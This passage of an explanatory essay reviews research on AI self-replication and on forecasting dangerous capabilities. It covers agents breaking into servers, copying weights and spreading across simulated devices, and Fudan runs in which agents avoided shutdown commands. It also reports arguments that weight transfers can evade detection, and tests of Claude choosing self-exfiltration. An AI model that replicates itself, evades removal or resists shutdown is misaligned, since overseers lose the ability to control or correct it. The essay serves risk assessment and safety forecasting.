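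- **Spreading through a network.** An agent started on a network of eight simulated Android devices and tried to install a model on all of them. GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

At 0.39 tokens per second, the fifteen boxes would write about 34,000 tokens a day. If taking over new devices and setting up a copy took 50,000 tokens, the group would need a day and a half to write them, and the new copy would need another fifteen or so boxes to run at the same speed. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. That is slow for malware, but a population that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in a month if nothing stops it. Zhou and Freeman point out that nobody could switch off the population from one central place.

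The network test was much simpler than a real attack. The simulated devices had a debugging connection that required no password, so the agent didn't have to break in. GLM-5.2 also never copied itself. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, on each device. Tom's Hardware reports that no other open-weight model in the test could finish the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help but did not manage to do so usefully.

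Anthropic has shown that a small model can install models, that a somewhat larger one can run on television boxes, and that a very large one can direct the spread, but it has not shown one model doing all three. As Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this. They call the network results an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

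### The dispute over unrealistic environments

| | Model in control | Model copied | Access to the new machine | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, March 2025 | The tested model | Itself | Credentials in the prompt | 7 of 10 trials |
| Air and colleagues, open-weight models | The tested model | Itself | Break-in through an easy flaw | 16 of 48 runs |
| Air and colleagues, API models | Claude or GPT, on its developer's servers | Qwen3.5-122B | Break-in through an easy flaw | 29 of 36 runs |
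| Zhou and Freeman, network test | GLM-5.2, on a separate server | Llama 3.1 8B | Connection without a password | All 8 devices in 4 of 5 trials |

The most common complaint is that the environments were too permissive, and a comparison between two of the studies supports it. Once Opus 4 had control of Palisade's server, it was in roughly the same position as the Fudan agents at the start of their runs, yet it finished in only 2 of 36 runs. Qwen2.5 32B, an older and weaker model, finished in 7 of 10 at Fudan. Opus 4 had a larger model to move, but the launch script and the well-organised folder at Fudan probably explain a good part of the gap, so success rates from such different environments reflect the test as much as the model.

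Air and colleagues concede that most of the complaint applies to their own work. Each of their websites had a single easy flaw and none of the defensive layers a real company would have, such as intrusion detection. The sites also stored login details for the server they ran on, which real ones rarely do. Air and colleagues reply that models are getting better at breaking into systems anyway, and that their main contribution concerns what happens after the break-in. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it leaves out the task of finding servers that have suitable GPUs, are reachable from the internet and are weak enough to break into, which they consider the likely bottleneck in the wild.

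Anthropic's choice of target is easier to defend, because household devices often have poor security and criminals already hijack them in huge numbers. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* cites Kimwolf, a network of more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices that Cybernews had reported on in 2025. It is generous to assume that a typical device accepts connections without a password, but much less so for the weakest few per cent.

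The objection that the controlling model ran elsewhere is harder to answer. The Fudan team had raised it in advance and used open-weight models for that reason, since a copy that relies on a company's server stops working when the company shuts that server down. Tom's Hardware applies the same reasoning to GLM-5.2 and concludes that the threat doesn't exist yet, because the models that can direct the spread are too big to run on the devices. Anthropic answers that the gap is closing, so the argument depends on its projection.

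Critics also doubt that a model could move its weights unnoticed. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 GB, so copying it would fill a one-gigabit connection for at least 16 minutes. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever people run AI models, and that their agents used several different methods, so defenders would have no fixed pattern to look for. In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and transferred nothing large from the original machine. Air and colleagues add that a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, while organisations take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion.

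The point about routine transfers is stronger, because these copies can run only on machines with large GPUs, where such transfers are normal. The ten-day figure covers intrusions of all kinds, and the owner of an expensive GPU would probably notice much sooner that something else was using it. Downloading from a public site helps only a model whose weights are already public.

An agent could avoid the problem by copying itself without the weights. The essay *personality self replicators* points out that agents built with frameworks such as OpenClaw are defined by text files of around 50 KB, about two million times smaller than the Qwen weights. But the new agent would still need a model to run on, and if that model were on a company's servers, the company could cut off the agent's access.

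### Why RepliBench found no credible threat

Black and colleagues tested replication skills with RepliBench in early 2025 and found no credible threat of self-replication, a month after the Fudan team had announced that models could already replicate themselves. Both findings can be true of the models of that time. The Fudan task resembles one of RepliBench's four domains, getting a copy running on a new machine, but with much of the preparation already done. RepliBench also included obstacles that models still couldn't overcome, such as identity checks and realistic defences around the weights. A model could therefore pass the Fudan test easily but be unable to obtain a machine to copy itself to.

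Palisade's results are harder to dismiss, partly because the models are newer. The best model in RepliBench was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is older than Opus 4, the model that scored 6% in Palisade's tests. The route to replication is also different, since an agent that steals computing power doesn't have to earn money or pass an identity check. Failures on those RepliBench tasks are therefore no longer reassuring for an open-weight model that breaks into servers.

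All three studies leave the obstacle of persistence largely untested. In the Fudan and Palisade tests, a copy counted as a success once it answered a message, and nobody then tried to find and remove it. The Fudan team reported that in some runs an agent avoided a shutdown command, but these runs took place in the team's own containers, with no defender looking for copies. Persistence matters because, under the formula above, a replicator that succeeds a third of the time still dies out if defenders remove copies faster than it makes them.

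### How Anthropic arrives at the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman write that if small models improve at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and that small replicators "may be possible soon after". Some news reports made a stronger claim. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* says small models could replicate autonomously by the end of the year. Zhou and Freeman's date is for matching GLM-5.2, a larger model that passed a simplified test.

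The projection has the form

date of match = today + (GLM-5.2's level − small models' level) / (small models' rate of improvement)

The network test can supply the first of these levels, because GLM-5.2 passed it. It can't show how fast small models are improving, because none of them finished it. That rate has to come from partial progress through the steps or from scores on other benchmarks.

The choice of measure could change the projected date considerably. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, rates GLM-5.2 as similar to GPT-5.2 overall but similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. Opus 4.6 passed Palisade's test 81% of the time. GPT-5.2 was not in that test, but the GPT models released before and after it scored 0% and 33% respectively. A small model that caught up with GLM-5.2 on general benchmarks might still be well behind it on the skills required for replication.

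An error in the rate matters less, because the projection covers only the 80 days from publication to the end of the year. If small models improved at half their historical rate, the projected date would move only to late March 2027. If they improved at the historical rate but were a year behind GLM-5.2 instead of 80 days, it would move to October 2027.

The projection also assumes that models with equal scores are equally likely to complete the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman report that models of 30 billion parameters and under can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. Because small error rates compound over a long sequence, a small model could match GLM-5.2 on a benchmark of short tasks and still fail most full attempts. It would also have to work on slow, limited hardware, which GLM-5.2 did not. However, GLM-5.2 may be much more capable than the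 task requires. The minimum capability needed lies somewhere between that of GLM-5.2 and that of the best model that failed, so a small model might succeed before it matches GLM-5.2.

Two earlier results suggest that small models may be closer to copying themselves than Anthropic's test implies, at least where GPUs are available. In Palisade's chain, a 27-billion-parameter model copied itself three times. Palisade also tested two Qwen models with 35 billion parameters each. The older one failed in all 25 of its runs, while its successor succeeded in 4 of 31. The successor also took control of the server in 81% of runs, up from 36% for the older model.

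The other comes from *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a worm around an open-weight model that runs on a single GPU. Over seven days in an isolated network of 33 machines, it copied itself to an average of 61.8% of them. The researchers had seeded the network with common vulnerabilities and written elaborate scaffolding to make up for the model's weaknesses. Devices without a GPU sent their queries to other machines that ran the model for them. The worm therefore doesn't fill the gap in Anthropic's tests, but it suggests that scaffolding could bring the date forward without a better model.

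There is little evidence from after the announcement. On 22 October, Saxton described giving a one-billion-parameter model control of three household devices from a cheap computer with 4 GB of memory. The model followed its rules at first, then issued a command to switch on a garage light that was not on its list and did not exist. One evening with a model that small barely tests Anthropic's claim, which concerns models up to thirty times larger. A proper test would repeat the eight-device experiment in January 2027 with the best models under 30 billion parameters, running on the devices they are supposed to take over.

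## Why training loss is predictable and task success often is not

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 are a well-known success in predicting a model's performance before its training ends. They include the loss forecast described earlier and a forecast of GPT-4's results on part of a coding test. OpenAI left out the part of the test that most resembles dangerous abilities.

### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

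HumanEval is a set of problems that each ask a model to write a function in the Python programming language. OpenAI fitted a curve to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute and registered its predictions before the training finished. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives the curve as

−mean(log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where C is training compute, α and k are positive constants, and a problem's pass rate is the share of the model's attempts that solve it. Suppose the left side halves with every tenfold increase in compute, going from 3.2 to 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4. The typical pass rate (the geometric mean over the problems) then goes from 4% to 20%, 45% and 67%. It starts slowly and then climbs fast, but a forecaster only has to extend the smooth curve and convert the result.

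This method can't handle a problem that a small model never solves, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI therefore used only a set of problems and models in which each model solved each problem at least once, given enough attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It reports that the predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. Outsiders can't check much of this, because OpenAI plotted only one group and withheld GPT-4's size, data and training compute.

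The 15 problems that OpenAI left out of its predictions matter most for forecasting self-replication. Developers want early warning of abilities that small models don't have yet, and these problems require such abilities.

OpenAI also conceded that some abilities remain hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, which collected tasks on which larger models do worse. The model reads about a bet and has to say whether taking it was a good decision, given the odds. Suppose a bettor wins a bet that had a 90% chance of losing $50 and a 10% chance of winning $5. The right answer is no, because the bet loses $44.50 on average. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in all the worked examples in the prompt, the good bets win and the bad bets lose. A model can easily learn from them the wrong rule that a bet was good if it paid off.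 Among smaller models, performance fell as size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues collected many cases of sudden improvement in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if models do no better than random guessing below a certain scale and much better above it. They plotted eight examples from five families of models, all tested with a few worked examples in the prompt. Four of the eight came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of over 200 tests. Another was TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model answers questions truthfully. DeepMind's Gopher models did no better than chance on it until the largest, with 280 billion parameters and 5 × 10^23 operations of training, which scored more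 than 20% above chance. Only one Gopher model beat chance, so the plot can't show whether the ability appeared suddenly or grew steadily between the two largest model sizes.

The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* counts 137 abilities in the full list from Wei and colleagues. It also mentions three-digit addition and program synthesis, where scores jumped even though the models got steadily better at predicting text in general.

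In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps are a mirage created by the scoring. If an addition counts as correct only when every digit is correct, the score is a product of the accuracies on each digit, like the success rate of a ten-step replication, and it can stay near zero while those accuracies steadily improve. A test with too few questions can also hide gradual improvement. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will score zero on a 100-problem test about 90% of the time. With a continuous score, such as the probability the model gives to each correct digit, the improvement often looks gradual.

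The argument doesn't explain every jump. The survey notes that Wei and colleagues had considered that the choice of score might explain part of the effect, but it also cites later evidence of jumps under continuous scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that, by the 2023 paper's count, 8% of the BIG-Bench tasks with pronounced jumps remained emergent.

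Each replication attempt either succeeds or fails, because a half-installed model isn't a copy. Giving partial credit for incomplete attempts smooths the graph without changing this. But a forecaster wants to know how often attempts succeed, and that rate can rise gradually. It can also matter long before a tester would notice it. If 10,000 agents each tried once, with a success rate of one in a thousand, they would make about ten copies.

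The reply also leaves out the purpose of the smoother score. OpenAI used the logarithm of a pass rate because it could extend that curve and then convert the result back into a pass rate, which is more useful. A sudden jump can still be predictable if it follows from a smooth quantity in a known way.

Following the mirage argument, forecasters can extrapolate partial scores, but they still need a function that converts those scores into a rate of replication. The conversion is simple arithmetic on HumanEval, but for replication it requires knowing how partial scores combine into complete success, which depends on retries, shared causes of failure and what the environment lets the agent keep. Even if the steps are independent, a small error in the forecast for each step becomes a large one in the forecast for the whole task.

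### From log-likelihood to a right answer

Conversion can go wrong even on a multiple-choice test, where there is only one step and everything about it is known. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation from a predictable quantity to an unpredictable one:

1. The model gives the right answer a log-likelihood, the logarithm of its probability. With the sign changed, this is the loss on that one answer.
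2. Exponentiating gives the probability itself, out of everything the model might have written.
3. The tester discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%.
4. The option with the largest share becomes the model's answer. Accuracy is 1 if it is the right one and 0 if not.

"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured, for each question, how closely the score followed training compute within a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the correct answer. Converting log probabilities to probabilities didn't change the rank correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. The share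 of questions above 0.75 dropped to 40% when the probability was rescaled to count only the listed answer options, and it dropped again when the score was accuracy. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

The damage begins at step 3 because that is where the wrong answers enter the calculation. Take a question with four options, and two models that both give the right answer a probability of 30%:

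| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong answer 1 | 25% | 35% |
| Wrong answer 2 | 15% | 15% |
| Wrong answer 3 | 10% | 10% |
| Any other text | 20% | 10% |
| Loss on the right answer | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Right answer's share of the four options | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| Brier score (0 is perfect) | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model has learned that one of the wrong answers is plausible, and it now gets the question wrong. Even a perfect forecast of the loss on the right answer would not have predicted this, because that loss is the same in both models. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the model's share for each answer and the correct value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. It changes much less abruptly than accuracy does, but it still depends on the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that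 it followed training compute no better than the share in step 3 did, and sometimes slightly worse. This counts against the idea that a continuous score is enough to make an ability predictable.

Using many questions doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. When probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the score changes only if one of them was close to overtaking the right answer, so the shifts don't cancel out as random errors would. A forecaster would need a separate trend for each wrong answer to each question. Schaeffer and colleagues saw some hope for this, because the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute grows. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and they left the forecasting to others.

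How far this applies to agents depends on how they choose actions. Suppose the options in the table are terminal commands. An agent that samples commands in proportion to their probabilities would pick the right one 30% of the time in both columns, but one that always takes the most probable command would go from always right to always wrong. HumanEval pass rates come from repeated attempts and don't depend on the ranking of four fixed options, which may be part of why OpenAI's forecast held up.

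### How many tests follow a curve

Multiple choice is only one kind of test, so it is worth knowing how often scores are predictable in general. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, which had related scores to how well models predict held-out text. In the favourable case the relation has the form

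score = a × exp(cx) + b

where x measures the model's error on the held-out text and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend, or were too noisy to be of use.

The result can also depend on the seemingly harmless choice of held-out text. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on C4 and others on RedPajama, two large collections of text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, both groups followed the same curve when the researchers measured the error on C4. When they measured it on programming code, the C4 models seemed much better at HellaSwag for the same error. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same switch reversed which collection looked better. Anyone forecasting replication ability would face this choice too,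 since replication draws on both code and ordinary language.

Whether a trend appears also depends on how the experiment is set up. Lourie and colleagues compare two research projects that had ten tasks in common, and show three on which the trends differed. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the first project, which used fewer answer choices, but followed a clean curve in the second. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the first project's models showed a trend, but the second project's did not because their losses covered too narrow a range.

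The BoolQ case suggests that the 39% figure partly reflects how the experiments were done. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might look regular with a wider range of models, and Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques may overcome the difficulties. The data also come from only two projects, and the models in the second had at most a billion parameters. Still, a developer who wants to forecast self-exfiltration would usually have fewer models and fewer test items than these projects did. Gadre and colleagues had reported clearer trends when they averaged over dozens of benchmarks, but an average is of limited use to someone worried about a single ability.

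### Identical runs with different results

Most scaling studies train one model at each size, because training is expensive. Zhao and colleagues instead trained hundreds of small models, changing only the random seed between models of the same size. The seed is a number that fixes the starting weights and the order in which a model sees its training data. For one task, adding long numbers, they trained 200 models at each size on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

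At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle the longer numbers and one that hadn't. As model size increased, some seeds improved steadily and others jumped suddenly, even with the same data and settings. The share of seeds that succeeded grew much more gradually. No model with fewer than three layers could do the task, but most runs succeeded only at sizes well above that minimum.

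Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous score, the loss on the digit the model predicted worst, and still found the two groups. These jumps therefore weren't an artefact of scoring.

This could badly mislead someone who trains one model per size. Suppose the chance that a run acquires some ability rises smoothly with size, from 10% to 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive sizes. About a third of developers who train one model at each size would see the ability appear at the third size and stay. Nearly a quarter would see it only at the fourth. Another quarter would see it appear and then vanish at some larger size, and might conclude that the ability scales irregularly.

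Tiny models doing addition are very different from frontier systems, so Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5, a family of real language models. Training these repeatedly from scratch would have cost too much, so they scrambled the last attention layer and the output layer in 80 different ways and retrained each version on a mixture of news text and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. With 10% MMLU in the mixture, the half-billion-parameter versions split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the 1.5-billion-parameter versions were in the upper range. The split mostly reflects whether a model learned to answer in the required format, a modest ability. But the loss on MMLU also split into two groups, while training loss across the 80 runs formed a single smooth hump, so a developer could not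 have told from the spread of training losses that the runs differed in this way.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models closer to ordinary ones. The models came from Pythia, an open family, with ten complete training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared once in the prompt. Some runs of the smaller models never learned to do this. Every run at 160 and 410 million parameters learned it, but at an unpredictable point in training, which came earlier on average in larger models. The probability of the correct number stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved checkpoint and the next.

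They traced the change to attention, the part of the model that determines which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. When they copied the attention patterns of 16 components from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the ability. This is good evidence that something in the model changes abruptly.

Chance differences between training runs mattered less in the larger Pythia models, which is mildly encouraging. But this may only be because the task had become easy for them, whereas the abilities that worry evaluators are the ones the largest models are just beginning to acquire. Nobody trains a frontier model ten times to measure how much chance affects those abilities.

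### Whether loss can stand in for ability

Even predicting loss can take many training runs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted loss curves to models of only 4 to 34 million parameters. Trying 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size gave no usable curve, 64 gave a rough one, and 256 gave an accurate one. That curve predicted the loss of models up to about eight times larger. Beyond that, curves fitted to different samples of runs gave increasingly different predictions, mainly because each sample produced a different estimate of the lowest possible loss. A group with a few small models therefore shouldn't expect to repeat OpenAI's forecast over a factor of 10,000 in compute.

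The same paper defends loss as a guide to ability, arguing that two models trained on the same data and with equal loss have equal abilities, whatever their size or design. This claim is narrow enough to be consistent with Lourie's own results from 2025. Researchers can use it to choose the better of two designs by comparing their losses, but they can't use it to predict which abilities will come with a loss that no model has reached yet, as a safety forecast must. At least near the point where an ability first appears, the claim is also hard to reconcile with the runs of Zhao and colleagues that split into two groups. Lourie and colleagues checked it on easier cases, tasks where small models already make visible progress.

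In practice, developers change the data from one generation of models to the next, and Lourie and colleagues accept that this breaks the link between loss and ability. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, show how weak the link can then become. They ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on general web text and compared this with the models' ranking on hard problems in mathematics, science and programming. The rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Measures of how well each model predicted the text of an expert's solution reached 0.81, so a model's predictions can still be informative if the text is relevant to the task. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, improved forecasts by giving weak models hints that made the task easier, which cut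 the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

These findings weaken the case for predicting test scores from loss. Compute still predicts loss, provided the developer tunes the small runs well and doesn't extrapolate too far from too little data. The experiments provide little evidence on whether test scores predict real-world ability, because almost none of them involved agents. HumanEval comes closest, but there the model writes one function at a time and has no machine to operate. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention long agent tasks only as future work.

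Agents could be less predictable than these tests, because more of their ability comes from training that the loss curve doesn't cover. GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after OpenAI fine-tuned it with human feedback, but METR found that METR's own agents completed more tasks with the fine-tuned release than with an earlier version. But an agent can often retry a failed command or find another approach, so its success depends less on whether the model happens to give one wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.

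## Predicting an ability while small models still fail

Small models never solve most of the problems available for forecasting self-replication, and OpenAI's curve for GPT-4 could not use such problems. Researchers have tried to get around this by sampling far more answers, fine-tuning small models on the task, studying the few prompts most likely to produce harmful behavior, and giving the models part of the solution.

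### What a run of failures rules out

If an agent succeeds with probability p at each independent attempt, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate compatible with n failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent fails all 50 of its attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 5.8%, so a tester cannot rule out that it succeeds about once in every 17 tries. After n failures and no successes, this limit is roughly 3/n, so a tester would need about 30,000 failures to rule out a success rate of 1 in 10,000.

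An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt has only about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 test attempts, but it would succeed about 100 times in a million attempts.

Testing the steps separately can reduce the number of failures needed, but the formulas of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues imply that this works only in some environments. Take a task with four steps and suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that an agent making a million single-step attempts has at most a 1% chance of finishing. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, 75 failures at each step are enough, or 300 in total. If the agent keeps its progress, the developer needs about 4.3 million. (Both figures rest on the two untested conditions described earlier.)

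When small models all score zero on a test, their scores show no trend to extrapolate. Three scores of zero are equally consistent with the ability appearing in the next model and with it never appearing.

### Sampling until something works

The most direct remedy is to give the small model many more attempts at each problem. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a procedure for this called PassUntil in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. The model attempts a problem until it has succeeded r times, and the tester divides r by the number of attempts. They set r as low as 1 or 2 and capped the attempts at around 100,000. With r set to 1, a model that first solves a problem on its 20,000th try gets an estimated success rate of 1 in 20,000, whereas an ordinary test would have recorded zero.

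With so few successes, each estimate is rough and on average too high. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the estimates average about nine times the true rate when r is 1, because a rare early success produces a very high estimate. Setting r to 2 cuts the average to about twice the true rate. The bias partly cancels out in comparisons between models tested the same way.

Hu and colleagues fitted the estimates with a curve similar to OpenAI's:

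success rate = exp(−cN^(−α))

Here N is the number of parameters, and c and α are positive constants. They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used those with up to 1.5 billion to predict the results of the largest. One prediction used average scores, and the other fitted a separate curve to each problem. For problems that small models had solved too rarely, the second method used the loss on the correct answer. They tested the models on HumanEval, working out dates, and naming films from strings of emojis.

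| | Actual success rate | Predicted from averages | Predicted problem by problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Dates, second series | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Films, second series | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper's headline error of 0.05% is the smallest of these eight predictions. The other seven were off by 2% to 21% of the actual value. That is still good for success rates this low, but the extrapolation was short. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.6 times as much compute.

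The method did less well on eight tasks that require a model to follow deliberately strange patterns. On five of them, success rose faster than the curve allows. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models still scored zero after 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues fitted these curves afterwards and did not claim to have predicted the results.

They also showed mathematically that if a task has several steps and the success rate at each follows the curve, success on the whole task rises more slowly than the curve, because the hardest step eventually limits it. If a model has several ways to succeed and the best one decides the result, success rises faster than the curve. They derived this second result for different mechanisms inside the model, but the same mathematics would apply to different routes into a server. Replication has many steps and many routes, so a forecaster who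 used this curve would not know whether success would rise faster or slower than predicted.

Cost is the other obstacle. Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes per replication, so 100,000 attempts would take 6 to 11 years of machine time for each model and task. A developer could run the attempts in parallel but would still have to pay for all of them.

### Fine-tuning small models to locate the jump

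Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict the point at which an ability will first appear, using only models that don't yet have it. They describe a score as a line with a bend in it:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

The forecaster wants to know E, the training loss at which the model's score starts to improve. While the model's training loss L is above E, it scores B, roughly what it would get by guessing. Once L falls below E, the score rises with slope A.

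Fine-tuning a model on examples of the task moves the bend towards weaker models, and more examples move it further. The forecast uses this shift:

1. Take saved checkpoints of a small model from different points in its training, all of which fail the task.
2. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different amounts of task data, down to a few hundred examples, and test them.
3. Fit the curve E(D) = k(log D)^α + C, which describes how the bend moves with the number of examples D.
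4. Extend this curve back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is the loss at which a model without fine-tuning should begin to succeed.

Snell and colleagues used checkpoints of an open model with 3 billion parameters to predict results for versions with 7 and 13 billion. The predicted bend was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tests. They then removed the more advanced checkpoints to see how early the prediction would have worked. On MMLU, it worked with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model had used, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 3.9 times less. The lead was smaller on CommonsenseQA, at 1.9 times, and on CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical, at 2.3 times.

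An error of 0.1 in loss can mean a large error in compute. On the Farseer curve described earlier, cutting the loss from 1.86 to 1.76 takes about eight times as much compute, which is more than any of these leads. Other model families have different curves, and many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1, but a forecast could be within 0.1 and still be wrong by a whole generation of models.

The same researchers tried their method on one harder case, the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS. Meta's Llama 2 models almost never solve these problems, and even the 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16% of them. The method predicted that the success rate would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The researchers had no larger Llama 2 model to test this prediction on.

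A lead of about four times in compute is short compared with the hundredfold increase in effective compute that made METR's researchers worry about the next generation of models. Snell and colleagues also doubt that the method would work as well for agents, which have to combine many skills. To predict when large models will be able to replicate, a developer would have to train small models on records of successful replications, and so teach them to replicate.

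### From a thousand queries to a million

A finished model may also do things in use that it never did in testing, because users send it far more requests than testers do. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast such behavior from a small test.

They start from the fact that a prompt which fails to produce a harmful answer in one try still has some probability of producing it. A tester with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate this directly for a particular answer, however small it is. Most of the risk comes from the few worst prompts, so they study how the worst prompt gets worse as the number of prompts grows. Let Q(n) be the probability that a prompt must reach to rank in the top 1 in n. They assume that

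−log Q(n) = k × n^(−c)

where k and c are positive constants, and they fit these to the ten worst prompts in the test. The assumption comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the chance is 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts, 1.7% for the worst of 100,000, and 6.5% for the worst of a million. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably not have produced a single harmful answer.

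Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these misses probably involve tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the worse error for safety.

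The same paper includes a test on self-exfiltration. The researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude various jobs and personalities, then asked it two-option questions in which one option was to move its weights or important information elsewhere. Across these questions and similar ones about seeking power and avoiding shutdown, the forecast was off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points where no prompt in the test had made the bad option the more likely choice. The forecast covers only what Claude chooses on a questionnaire and doesn't measure whether Claude could carry out that choice.

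This method also extrapolates to more uses of a single finished model, whereas PassUntil and fine-tuning extrapolate to a larger model at the same task. Success at one kind of extrapolation is not evidence of success at the other, and a developer planning a new model needs both. If the next model will succeed at something in 1 of 10,000 attempts, a million independent attempts will produce about 100 successes. When the model is widely used, however, those successes may depend on a few unusual prompts or targets.

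A tester might adapt the approach to abilities by replacing prompts with targets. They could measure an agent's chance of breaking into each of 1,000 servers, then estimate its chance against the weakest of a million. However, they couldn't calculate the probability of a whole break-in directly, as they can for a fixed sentence, because it depends on how the server responds at each step. They would have to repeat the full attempt many times on every server.

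### Giving the models part of the answer

van Adrichem and colleagues make the task easier instead of sampling more. They turn a benchmark into a series of versions with a hint level H, where H = 0 is the original, and tested three kinds of hint:

- **Truncation** shows the model the first part of a correct solution. At H = 0.3 it sees the first 30%.
- **Masking** shows the whole solution with a random share of the words hidden. At H = 0.3 it sees 30% of them.
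- **Logit mixing** lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token. Before every token, a model gives each candidate a score, called a logit. The tester adds H times the teacher's logits to those of the model under test, then samples from the total.

For the first two, they remove the final answer from the solution so that the model cannot just copy it.

Scores rose smoothly with H, even for models that scored almost nothing without help. More help also had much the same effect as more scale, which allowed the researchers to describe both with one law:

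accuracy = max(F, A_low + (A_high − A_low) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

- C is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute, or of the number of parameters.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.
- A_low and A_high are the levels at which the S-curve starts and ends.
- β₁ is the effect of a tenfold increase in scale, β₂ is the effect of one unit of help, and β₃ positions the curve.
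- F is a floor, the score at which weak models remain until the curve rises above it.

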